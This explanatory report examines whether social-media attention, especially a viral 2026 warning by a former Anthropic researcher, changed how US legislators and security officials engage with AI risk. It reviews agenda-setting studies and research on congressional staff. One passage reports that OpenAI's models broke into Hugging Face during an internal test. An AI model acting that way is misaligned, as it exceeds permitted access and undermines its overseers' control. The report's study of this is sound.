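# Whether social-media attention shapes how politicians and national-security officials engage with AI risk

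## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial-intelligence systems, ranging from misuse and accidents to loss of human control or human extinction. Much of the public argument about it takes place on social media. The question is whether that argument changes how much attention politicians and national-security officials give to AI risk, and whether their attention then leads to action. Because this is a question about cause and effect, the order in which events reach the news is poor evidence for an answer.

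On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was among those who responded, and he pushed a bipartisan bill that would make AI developers build a "kill switch" into their systems.

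The post cannot have caused the bill's introduction, although the order of events given above might suggest that it led to the reply and then to the bill. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the bill on 23 July, almost seven weeks before the post, according to Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had disclosed that its own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during an internal test. The post may still have led Lieu to talk about the bill more, persuaded colleagues to support it or improved its chances of passing, but the dates don't show whether it did any of these.

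### Attention, position and action

Attention means how often an official speaks, writes or asks about an issue, which researchers can measure by counting posts, speeches and questions at hearings. Political scientists call it agenda-setting when one group's attention to an issue raises another's. Studies of Twitter in the 2010s tried to establish whether Congress followed the public in this way or led it. Attention is distinct from an official's position, which is what he or she believes about the issue and wants done, and both are distinct from action. Engagement covers attention and whatever follows it, including meetings, letters, hearings, bills, votes, orders and spending.

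An official can pay attention to a message and still reject it. Two days after Coxon's post, President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and that his worry was losing to China, according to The Indian Express's *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*. A count of officials' remarks about AI and extinction would include that one, even though he rejected the warning. Trump had changed the issue frame, which is the aspect of an issue that someone presents, such as AI as economic innovation, as an ethical problem or as competition with a foreign power. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the Commerce Department, was readier to legislate, but he also framed the issue differently from Coxon. He was working on a bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", as Gold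 (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Coxon had warned about companies racing to build self-improving machines, and even a good bill against AI-assisted weapons might do little about that.

Lawmakers can also support action on AI without agreeing with Coxon. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. But the lawmaker favoured a special committee on AI, partly because the lawmaker's own staff would then not have to learn the subject.

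Attention often doesn't lead to legislation, at least for a while. Solender found no sign that House Republican leaders regarded the matter as pressing. They planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, and the House had four working days left before the November election. Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Introducing a bill takes a member little effort, and most bills never leave committee. A rise in speeches is therefore weak evidence of a change in position, and a new bill is weak evidence that law will follow.

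### How a post reaches an official

Social-media attention reaches politicians most directly when they read the posts themselves. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida both posted on X about the September warnings. Even these posts show only that the subject had reached them, or whoever writes their posts.

Staff often watch the platforms for a member, decide what is noise and put the rest into a summary or a draft statement, so the member can respond to a post without having seen it. News coverage is another route, and for a busy legislator it may be the most common. Cruz discussed Coxon's warning on the daytime television programme *The View*, and TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) attributed the central claim to an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. A senator could have learned of the warning from this coverage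 without opening X. If legislators usually learn of posts this way, the decisions of a few editors matter more than the number of people who shared the post.

Constituents may also see a post and then call or write to their representative. Their messages give the representative information that a view count doesn't, because they come from people who can vote for or against that representative.

Finally, an adviser or outside expert may inform a politician or official about the matter, often in a private briefing (a closed meeting, classified or not). Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. During the September alarm, he had a meeting planned with one representative, and about six members came by with basic questions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi)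 relayed this account from the magazine *Intelligencer* in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The public alarm may well have brought the members to the meeting, but what they learned there came from Soares, who had been making the same case for years.

Some influence on politicians happens outside social media. Gold reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished text of Cruz's bill while the public argued about Coxon. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, includes a statement from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the company had put its policy ideas into legislative language and shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. Anyone who tracks only posts and bills will miss these private exchanges and may attribute their effects to the posts.

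### The officials under comparison

In this report, a general politician is an elected official, or an adviser to one, who has no specialist security duty. This includes most legislators and most of their staff. A security official is someone in a defence, intelligence, cyber or national-security body. Security officials include both career specialists, who stay when governments change, and political appointees, who usually leave.

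In practice, politicians and national-security officials work on the same decisions. Under Lieu's bill, as described in Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Homeland Security secretary, an appointee, could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and would act through the government's cybersecurity agency, whose staff are largely career specialists. The two groups also overlap. Senator Mark Warner answers to voters in Virginia and, as a longtime member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, hears classified briefings. He has proposed mandatory review of AI systems by the National Security Agency, according to a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In Britain, the ministers who run the defence and interior departments are normally elected members of Parliament.

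There are good reasons to expect social media to move politicians more than security staff. Politicians face elections, though the pressure this creates depends on how important voters consider an issue, and voters can agree with a warning without ranking it high. In polling by David Shor that thezvi quoted after the post, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance. Politicians also cover everything from farm subsidies to foreign wars, and need some signal of what matters this week. A cyber analyst who works on AI thinks about it with or without a viral post, and may have classified information that already covers the post's claims or shows them to be mistaken.

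Secrecy limits what officials may say in public, so they look unresponsive whether or not they are.

The contrast between politicians and national-security officials could still be small. Appointees answer to politicians, so an elected leader who becomes alarmed, or who dismisses the alarm, can change an agency's priorities even if none of its analysts has looked at X. Specialists also read the same platforms as everyone else. AI researchers announce results and resignations there, and an official who follows the field will probably follow those researchers.

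### Four obstacles to inference

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident or an attack, that draws public and official attention at once. The Hugging Face breach was one. In the same week, it prompted Lieu and Moran's bill and had Trump's top technology adviser monitoring the situation, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). Such an event can make online discussion and official activity rise together even when neither affects the other. The event can also get too much credit for what follows it. The FRONTIER Act, a second House bill on advanced AI, came from a draft its sponsors had produced in June, according to Broadband Breakfast, although it also arrived in late July and so looks like a reaction to the breach.

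Officials may also lead the public. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had been questioning Anthropic about security incidents in letters of 10 August and 2 September, and Rep. Casar's office (2026) published the second. The week before Coxon's post, he and Senator Bernie Sanders had also proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking, as Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reported. According to the blogger Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, Sanders and other prominent Democrats then helped to spread the post. Some of the apparent public pressure on politicians therefore came from people whose attention politicians had drawn to the post.

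Organised amplification can be mistaken for public opinion. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a partisan account that relies on reporting by Pirate Wires, alleged that a communications firm had worked with Coxon on his publicity. Coxon denied working with any organisation before he posted, but acknowledged that a group chat of about ten people helped spread the message. The one email behind the allegation is dated the day after the post, so it cannot show that anyone arranged the post's first surge. Even if Coxon's account is entirely accurate, the post's view count does not measure what voters in any one district think. RedState put the count at more than 170 million, and a figure like that includes people abroad, repeat views and views that came from the platform's algorithm promoting the post.

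The last obstacle is that much security work leaves no public record. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, apparently after Amazon warned it privately that it might be possible to bypass the models' safeguards. Nobody has identified a viral post that prompted the decision, and the government gave no public explanation. Four members of the House had to write to the commerce secretary to ask what risk his department had seen, according to the website of Congressman Sam Liccardo, one of the four. A researcher who counted public statements would have found very little attention to AI risk in the office that made the decision. Such counts generally understate the attention of security staff relative to that of politicians, because politicians publicize their attention and security staff are often not allowed to mention theirs.

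### What better evidence looks like

Checking the order of events is the easiest test, and it rules out a surprising number of claims. LaCasse (2026), writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the Senate bill that Cruz was preparing with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the majority leader, John Thune. The article cited Semafor, but Gold, who wrote for Semafor, had described the bill as already in the works. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

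However, dates can be used to rule out a cause more easily than to establish one, and the date a bill is introduced is a late marker of when attention began. Lieu's bill has revenue thresholds, reporting deadlines and daily fines, which would be hard to draft in two days, so some of the drafting probably came before OpenAI's disclosure too. Evidence that a later post affected an existing bill would be a change after the post, such as new sponsors, a rewritten clause or an earlier hearing. Lieu's timetable barely changed. He was already calling for passage within the year on 6 August, in an interview summarised on his website as Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), and in November he was still asking for passage before the Congress ended.

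Randomised contact is the strongest design available. A researcher randomly chooses which legislators' offices receive a message or briefing, then compares what the two groups do afterwards. A focusing event affects both groups alike, so it cannot explain a difference between them. The results may not apply to social-media attention, however, because a researcher's email is a much smaller intervention than a viral post. Researchers can't test a viral post in the same way because they can't hide it from half of Congress. Security agencies are also unlikely to let researchers run such experiments on their analysts.

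Officials' own accounts can offer reasons for their actions that dates and counts do not. Cruz called Coxon's warning "highly disturbing", but in the same television appearance he recalled Elon Musk telling him in January that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity. These are two possible causes of his concern, and he may not know himself which mattered more. Politicians also have reasons to shade such accounts, since they benefit from seeming responsive to the public and from seeming to have been worried first. An account is stronger evidence when the official gave it before the question of influence came up, or when it goes against the official's interest.

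The remaining approach is to find officials who never encountered the message and see whether they behaved differently. Few such people exist in Washington because Coxon's post was so widely seen. Legislators elsewhere might serve as a comparison, as might the response to earlier warnings that spread less widely. The Korea Times, carrying Reuters' reporting, noted that reaction in Congress was broader than after previous statements by AI company staff and included members who rarely join debates on AI. That is reasonable evidence that something about September raised attention. But several well-known insiders had issued their warnings years before the Hugging Face breach, when Congress had seen no such incident recently, so the breach may explain part of the difference.

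## 2013 to 2019: whether Congress followed the public on Twitter

Long before Coxon's post, political scientists tried to find out whether legislators follow the public. Most of the older research measured public attention with monthly polls about the country's most important problem. Monthly figures can show that Congress and the public care about the same things, but they are poor at showing who moved first, because attention can rise and fall within a month. Twitter, as X was then called, gave researchers a daily record of both groups writing in the same format. One Twitter study covered everything Congress discussed in 2013 and 2014, and another covered only AI, from 2017 to 2019. A Swiss study applied the same method to newspapers, parties and politicians.

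### Predicting attention from past attention

All of these studies use vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each group's attention from its own past attention and the past attention of the other groups. With two groups and one week of history, there are two equations:

Congress this week = a₁ + b₁ × (Congress last week) + c₁ × (public last week) + error  
Public this week = a₂ + b₂ × (public last week) + c₂ × (Congress last week) + error

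The researcher estimates a, b and c from the data. The b terms capture habit. If members of Congress posted a lot about gun violence last week, they will probably post a lot about it this week. c₁ measures whether Congress follows the public. If it is further above zero than chance would explain, last week's public attention helps predict what Congress posts, beyond what Congress's own earlier posts predict. c₂ measures whether the public follows Congress. Researchers can add terms to include more groups or a longer history.

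This is prediction, which is weaker than causation. After a data leak, for example, citizens may post at once while a congressional office takes a day to draft a statement. The public then leads Congress in daily data, even if nobody in the office has looked at Twitter. The public can also appear to lead when people argue for days about an upcoming vote and members post about it only when it happens. Controlling for news coverage helps with such problems, but only to the extent that the researcher measures that coverage well.

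### The Congress of 2013 and 2014

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, collected 651,116 posts by members of the 113th Congress, excluding retweets, and about 45 million posts by citizens. They compared four samples of citizens. The general public was a random sample of about 25,000 American accounts, and the attentive public was 10,000 accounts that followed at least one of five large news organisations. The samples of Democratic and Republican supporters each had 10,000 accounts, which followed at least three members of Congress from one party and none from the other. The researchers also collected posts from 36 large media outlets to account for news coverage.

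The researchers sorted the posts by subject using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They treated each day's posts by one party in one chamber as a single document and had the program find 100 topics. Five people then removed the nonpolitical topics, such as Valentine's Day. Some of the remaining topics were the same issue in different words. Republicans and Democrats used separate vocabularies for the 2013 government shutdown, for example, and keeping those topics apart would have exaggerated how closely each party followed its own supporters. After merging such topics, the researchers had 46 issues, which included the minimum wage, Ebola and the use of military force in Syria, but not AI.

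The model used daily data and seven days of history. The table shows estimates of how much more attention members of Congress would pay to an issue if one group went from ignoring it to giving it 10% of its attention for a single day. The extra attention is in percentage points, added up over 15 days.

| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
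| Supporters of the members' own party | about 3 | about 3 |
| Supporters of the other party | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

The effects in the other direction were smaller. The gap was widest for Republican supporters, whose attention rose by only 1.25 points after the same increase among Republicans in Congress, and by 0.75 points after an increase among Democrats. Barberá and colleagues therefore concluded that legislators follow the public more than they lead it.

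But this compares shifts of equal size, which are more common in some groups than in others. Politicians devote much more of their posting to political issues than citizens do, so they are more likely to make a large change. The general public pays so little attention to politics that a 10-point jump on one issue is unlikely. The 1.5 to 2 points in the bottom row are therefore a poor guide to the general public's effect in an ordinary week.

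Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, somewhat overstates this work by citing it as finding that the general public does not lead the priorities of Congress. The general public has the smallest effect of the four groups, but the estimates are positive. On a few issues they are clearly distinguishable from zero, including student debt for Democrats and the use of force in Syria for Republicans. Barberá and colleagues call the support for such an effect "weak" and say that politicians rarely follow the general public, so Schiff's summary is close to their conclusion but omits the qualification.

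Barberá and colleagues also measured the general public less well than any other group. They report in a footnote that Twitter limited how many old posts they could download, so they are missing some of the 2013 posts for about 44% of the random accounts. Gaps like these add noise, which usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. They may also partly explain why members seemed slightly more responsive to the general public in 2014, an election year, than in 2013.

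Members followed the lead of their own supporters most closely on the issues those supporters cared about, such as gun violence for Democrats and the Internal Revenue Service scandal for Republicans. They did not follow the general public more closely on the issues it cared about. If the same holds for AI risk, members would respond most to a warning once their own party's supporters had taken it up as a cause, and much less to widespread but mild concern.

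None of this shows that Twitter itself influenced Congress. Barberá and colleagues used posts to measure what people were paying attention to, and they say explicitly that they were not assessing Twitter as an agenda-setting tool. They consider the news media the main way politicians and citizens learn each other's priorities. They cite survey evidence that politicians give social-media messages some weight, but less than other messages from constituents. They measured what members posted, which they treat as a first step towards action, and did not examine whether bills or votes followed.

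### Posts about AI from 2017 to 2019

Schiff asked the same question about AI alone. He collected 4.9 million public posts carrying the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. Of the 639 members whose accounts he found, 291 posted about it, and roughly one in 750 congressional posts was about it.

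The two sets of posts don't cover quite the same subject. Schiff searched Congress's posts for a long list of terms, including self-driving cars, facial recognition, deepfakes and algorithms, but searched the public's posts only for #AI. People who use that hashtag are also an unusual public, and they aren't necessarily voters or Americans. Schiff accepts this and defines his public as people with a heightened interest in AI, which makes them more like the attentive public of 2013 and 2014 than the random accounts. He presents his results as partly contradicting the earlier study, but the results may differ because the two studies sampled different people.

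He then used keyword lists to classify the posts by issue frame. Posts containing words such as "growth" or "startup" went in the innovation frame, those with "privacy" or "bias" in the ethics frame, and those with "China" or "arms race" in the competition frame. A post could fall into more than one frame. The next table shows how congressional posting changed in weeks when public posting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none really existed, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

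| Posts compared | Extra congressional posts a week | Weekly baseline | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation frame | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics frame | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition frame | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

These figures come from a regression that tests whether Congress posted more about AI in the same weeks as the public did, after removing trends and the carry-over from one week to the next. They do not come from vector autoregression. A slightly different version of the model gave nearly the same results. Because the association is within the same week, it can't show whether Congress's or the public's posting changed first.

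Schiff thinks that the influence ran mainly from the public to Congress, because a similar rise in congressional posting went with only 2.4% more posting by the public. The p-values weaken this argument, because they are almost identical in the two directions (0.003 and 0.002), as one would expect if both regressions were picking up the same correlation. Much of the difference between 22.4% and 2.4% could also come from the size of the two series. Congress averaged fewer than seven posts a week, so one or two more would be a rise of about a fifth, while the public averaged 31,000, and a total that large usually changes by a smaller percentage.

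Schiff also tried predicting congressional posts only from what the public had posted one, two or three weeks earlier. The effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. The public may still have led, because a member who responds to public discussion after two days usually does so within the same week, and weekly totals don't show who posted first. Schiff used weeks partly because Congress posted too little about AI for a daily analysis.

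Schiff's vector autoregression included the public, Congress and the *Times*, with two weeks of history. Public posting explained about 9% to 10% of the variance in congressional attention to AI, while Congress explained almost none of the variance in public attention. This is his best evidence that the public led. But when two groups move in the same week, the usual method attributes the shared movement to whichever group the researcher lists first, and Schiff doesn't give the order he used. Since he found so little when he looked at earlier weeks alone, some of the 9% to 10% may well reflect the same-week correlation.

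### How large the effect was

The 22.4% increase amounts to 1.49 more posts a week across the whole of Congress. Spread evenly over 535 members, that is one additional post about AI per member after about 359 weeks, or nearly seven years, of unusually heavy public discussion.

Some members probably responded more than others. In an analysis of individual members, Schiff found a stronger association among the 42 who had posted about AI at least ten times. For them, a rise of one standard deviation in public posting went with 0.13 extra posts a week per member, or about one every eight weeks. He takes this as a sign that public influence works directly through social media. But he chose these members because they posted a lot about AI, and people who post a lot about a subject have more room to vary how much they post.

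These totals also seem inconsistent. The 42 members together account for 5.45 extra posts a week, but the same kind of model applied to all 639 members gives only 1.10. Both figures could be right only if the other members posted less about AI when the public posted more, which seems unlikely. Schiff does not discuss the discrepancy. It's reasonable to believe that members who were already interested in AI responded more, but not to rely on the exact numbers.

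The baseline has a similar problem. The study covers 157 weeks, so 1,477 congressional posts should average about 9.4 a week, but the table gives a baseline of 6.66, which implies only about 1,046 posts. The 5,773 *New York Times* articles would average almost 37 a week, about twice the stated baseline of 18.56. Only the figures for the public are consistent. The appendices mention that Schiff removed duplicates and adjusted his keyword lists during the research. Either step could have left him with two versions of the data, but he doesn't link them to the gap or otherwise explain it. If the true baseline were 9.4 and the effect were still 1.49 posts, the increase would be about 16% instead of 22%.

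### Ethics, competition and the missing safety frame

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side. This is the study's most discouraging result for anyone interested in AI risk, since warnings about harm would fall mostly under ethics. But the evidence for it is thin. The published effect and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the ethics frame of roughly a 5% fall to a 31% rise, and an effect as large as the one for innovation is well within that range. Schiff does not test whether the two effects differ, and with so few congressional posts he probably could not have shown that they do. He acknowledges in his discussion of the results that the public may have had some influence on ethics, but omits this from the abstract.

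Measurement may account for some of the difference. Schiff checked his keyword lists against 1,000 public posts and 1,000 congressional posts that he had classified by hand. The lists worked well overall, but they missed 30% of the public posts about ethics, compared with 5% of those about innovation. Missing that many posts makes an association harder to detect.

Congress did change how it talked about AI. The ethics frame appeared in almost none of its AI posts at the start of 2017 and in about half of them by the end of 2019. Among members of the public using the hashtag, the share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8% over the same period. Campaigners, staff, hearings or events may have caused the shift in Congress, but Schiff's data can't distinguish between them. Experiments in which researchers contact legislators' offices can test some of these explanations better.

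Posts about competition with other countries similarly rose from almost nothing to about a quarter of congressional AI posts. Schiff suggests that politicians may look only to experts when the issue is geopolitical or military, which would explain why public posting made no detectable difference. The result is consistent with this, but he could not test whether Congress followed experts or security officials because he had no measure of what they were saying. Members might equally have been following party leaders, the White House or news about China.

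The null result also does not rule out public influence, because Congress produced only 187 posts in the competition frame in three years. The same rough calculation gives a confidence interval from an 18% fall to a 25% rise, which again includes an effect as large as the one for innovation. Barberá and colleagues' finding on Syria is another reason for caution, because the use of military force was one of the issues on which Republicans followed the general public most. Studies of security officials are a better source of evidence about expert influence.

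Schiff had no separate frame for AI safety. His ethics list includes "safe", "human control" and "threat", so a post about losing control of AI would usually count as ethics, along with posts about privacy, racial bias or unemployment. A post about autonomous weapons would fall under competition. Because "potential" is on the innovation list, a member's post about AI's "potential harm" would count towards both innovation and ethics. We therefore can't tell from the study whether public concern about extinction or catastrophic accidents affected Congress, even for the years it covers.

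Schiff notes that a 2017 analysis by the Department of Homeland Security had already treated such concerns as distinct, including "Threat to Humanity" among seven ways of presenting AI. He used three frames partly to keep the analysis simple, and acknowledges that a safety frame, which includes existential risk, became more prominent in the 2020s.

Schiff's data end almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few members of Congress had much reason to discuss AI in 2017, and few of their constituents had used anything like a modern chatbot. Members might respond more now that voters have their own experience of the technology, or they might respond less to any one burst of posts because they now hear about AI from many other sources. The study can't show which is right, and Schiff warns against applying his results to later years.

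### The part played by newspapers

If social media reaches politicians mainly through the press, a link between the public and Congress should also appear in the news, and Barberá and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Media outlets responded more to politically engaged citizens than to members of Congress, and most to party supporters. Changes in media attention also predicted changes in what Congress discussed. The news therefore seemed to strengthen the advantage that party supporters already had over the general public.

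For AI, Schiff found evidence for only the second half of this route, from news coverage to Congress. A one-standard-deviation rise in *New York Times* coverage was associated with 13.1% more congressional posts about AI in the same week (p = 0.024). Schiff detected no association between public use of #AI and the newspaper's coverage (p = 0.828). #AI posts therefore don't seem to have reached Congress through the *Times*, although other outlets may have paid more attention to them.

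Researchers in Switzerland looked at far more newspapers, which makes their study a useful comparison. In *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*, Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues (2021) classified about 2.78 million articles from 84 newspapers in 2018 and 2019, along with 6,500 posts by parties and 210,000 by individual politicians. They tracked the environment, Europe, gender equality and immigration. Their vector autoregression was modelled closely on the one for the 113th Congress, with daily data and seven days of history. It included no data series for ordinary citizens, so it can't show whether Swiss politicians followed the public.

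Gilardi and colleagues found that parties, newspapers and individual politicians influenced one another and that, overall, none led more than it followed. They had expected parties to lead newspapers and newspapers to lead individual politicians. The finding makes it harder to assume that a post reaches the newspapers first and then the politicians. A politician may be reacting to an article that a journalist wrote because other politicians had been posting about the subject. Journalists follow politicians on Twitter closely. During the 2019 Swiss election campaign, only about 15% of survey respondents said they paid attention to political news on social media, while more than half said they did so in newspapers.

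The environment was the exception. Parties' posts about it predicted newspaper coverage more than coverage predicted the posts, by about two percentage points. There were repeated climate strikes during 2019, and the Green parties made large gains in that October's election. Gilardi and colleagues suggest that advocacy campaigns can both help parties to push an issue and limit their freedom to avoid it. That seems plausible, but it also means that the protests may have prompted both the parties and the newspapers, with the parties just posting sooner.

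## How staff and briefings change what legislators do

Counts of posts can show that a legislator took up a subject, but not how it reached them. It usually reaches an aide first. A member of the House may employ up to 18 full-time staff, and a senator can have dozens. Staff handle the mail, meet lobbyists and draft advice, so if social media changes what legislators do about AI risk, much of the change probably passes through them. Political scientists have surveyed and interviewed staff, and run experiments that randomly chose which legislators received an email or a briefing.

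### What an office counts

The 18 senior congressional aides interviewed for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) said that their offices generally log every letter, email and phone call in a database, which staff can sort by issue and by the constituent's position. When House Republicans introduced a bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, for example, aides tracked how many people contacted the office for and against it. Aides often use these totals when they recommend a vote. They also review the most common subjects at a weekly meeting with the member, where the office decides its priorities. A member may therefore learn how many constituents wrote about AI without reading any of their letters.

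Legislators' offices have no standard process for tracking posts on X. Only some offices went beyond their standard methods by monitoring constituents' comments on social media, using polls or holding town halls. An office would generally have counted a constituent who phoned about Coxon's warning, but could easily have missed one who only shared it on X.

Staff do notice comments under the member's own posts, and they say that a few are enough. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit organisation, surveyed 260 congressional staff between 12 October and 13 December 2010. As infoDOCKET's *New Report* (2011) summarised the results, offices were using social media alongside traditional tools to gauge public opinion. For the Congressional Management Foundation's *#SocialCongress 2015* (2015), staff estimated how many similar comments on one post it took for their office to pay attention.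 Of those who answered, 35% said fewer than 10, 45% said 10 to 30 and 21% said more than 30, according to The Hill's *Want to be heard by Congress?*

The comments also had to arrive quickly. Staff tended to review only those from the first 24 hours, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *New Report Outlines How Congress and Citizens Interact on Social Media* (2015). The Christian Science Monitor's *Can social media change the way lawmakers connect with constituents?* reported that 54% would review a comment six hours old, but only 23% would review one more than a week old. This routine suits a sudden alarm much better than a concern that builds over months.

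These surveys are weak evidence about influence. According to HuffPost, the 2015 report used 116 responses from communications directors, legislative directors and legislative assistants. They were describing their own offices, which they have reason to present as attentive, and some of them manage the offices' social-media accounts. "Pay attention" could mean anything from reading the comments to changing the member's plans. The answers also concern comments on a member's own post, whereas Coxon's warning appeared on his own account. The survey predates chatbots that can write thirty different comments in seconds, which may have made staff more suspicious of small numbers of comments.

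At least some political campaigns in 2016 had fewer reservations about treating posts as public opinion. For *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, McGregor interviewed 13 professionals from that year's presidential campaigns about how they used social media to understand and represent public opinion. So small a sample from presidential campaigns doesn't show what a typical House office does. But if politicians' advisers treat posts as public opinion, a viral warning can affect them even when the people sharing it are nothing like the electorate.

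Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, using interviews and a survey of staff, that congressional offices both record what constituents send and ask stakeholders for their views. Some of the messages in an office's database may therefore exist because the office asked for them. A researcher who saw letters followed by a speech could easily conclude that the letters prompted the speech, when the member had already chosen the subject.

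### How well staff know their constituents

Most constituents never write to their legislators, so logging messages doesn't tell an aide what most of them think. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors to test how well senior aides knew constituents' opinions. They received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices supplied 54% of the sample but employed 43% of senior staff in Congress. The sample was otherwise similar to senior staff as a whole.

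More than 80% of the aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to the advice they gave. The researchers then asked them to estimate what percentage of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, and compared the guesses with estimates of actual opinion, mostly from a national survey of about 50,000 people.

Nine in ten aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. On repealing the Affordable Care Act, every Democratic aide guessed too low and nearly every Republican aide guessed too high. Aides who had worked in Congress longer were no more accurate, and those who expected a close election were not much more accurate. Among Republican aides who expected their boss to win by only two points, the estimated error on background checks was still about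 43 percentage points.

Part of the explanation seems to be that aides assumed other people agreed with them. On every issue, aides who supported a policy estimated significantly higher public support for it than those who opposed it. The gap ranged from 17 points on infrastructure spending to 36 on gun checks.

The other likely explanation for the aides' errors is which interest groups they relied on. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups, relative to unions and environmental or gun-control groups, tended to make larger errors. This is only a correlation, and most of the business groups in the survey were also conservative, so it is hard to separate the effect of money from that of ideology. Democratic and Republican aides also valued different sources. Among Democratic aides, 49% considered information from unions very or extremely important, compared with 7% of Republican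 aides. For information from party leaders, the figures were 55% and 21%.

Two small experiments within the survey tested the influence of such groups more directly. In the first, aides saw a list of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy and said how many had, without saying which. For half the aides, the list also included a group that had donated to their member's campaign. These aides counted 3.30 items on average, against 2.84 for the others. The difference implies that about 45% had gained a new perspective from a donor, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 100%. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues describe these aides as having changed their opinion, which is a stronger claim than the question's wording supports.

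In the second experiment, which is more useful for thinking about campaigns on AI, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill, and the researchers randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when the writers were simply constituents and 29% when they belonged to a non-profit citizens' group. Each group had only 17 to 36 aides and the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. The result still suggests that an AI company could make an impression by asking its workers to write, and that staff might give less weight to letters organised by a safety group. The safety group's letters wouldn't be useless, though, because the differences in whether aides would mention the letters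 to their boss were too small to distinguish from chance.

AI was not among the five policies. But gun control and health care had been prominent for years, and Congress had recently voted on both, so aides are unlikely to understand their constituents' views on AI any better than their views on those issues. With AI, aides would have to judge how much people cared as well as whether they were worried. An office with little sense of opinion on a subject may give a burst of calls or comments more weight than it deserves.

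### Emails about AI

Only one of the experiments on contacting legislators concerned AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. (Daniel Schiff also carried out the study of #AI posts.) They randomly assigned six versions of the email. Each version contained a story, expert information or, as a control, some background about the think tank, and framed the issue as either technological competition or ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*).

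All the emails invited legislators to a webinar about AI. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone clicked on the material provided, clicked to register or attended. Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so the absolute differences may be small. For example, a 34% increase would raise a 3% response rate to about 4%. The person who clicked may also have been an aide rather than the legislator.

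The issue frame made no difference for either party. Legislators' offices responded to both ethics and competition when someone wrote to them directly, which is another reason not to read the null results for those subjects in Schiff's Twitter study as indifference. But a wrongful arrest is a much more familiar harm than human extinction, and the experiment didn't test a warning about losing control of AI. Legislators' reactions may also have become more partisan since 2021. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* has since used a survey of 129 state legislators to examine whether AI policy is losing its early bipartisan character.

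Offices were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed laws on AI, or if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff note that the legislatures with the least access to information were therefore also the hardest to reach. Members of Congress might be receptive, since Congress has far more staff than most state legislatures and has passed little AI legislation, but they also receive far more email, which may make them harder to reach.

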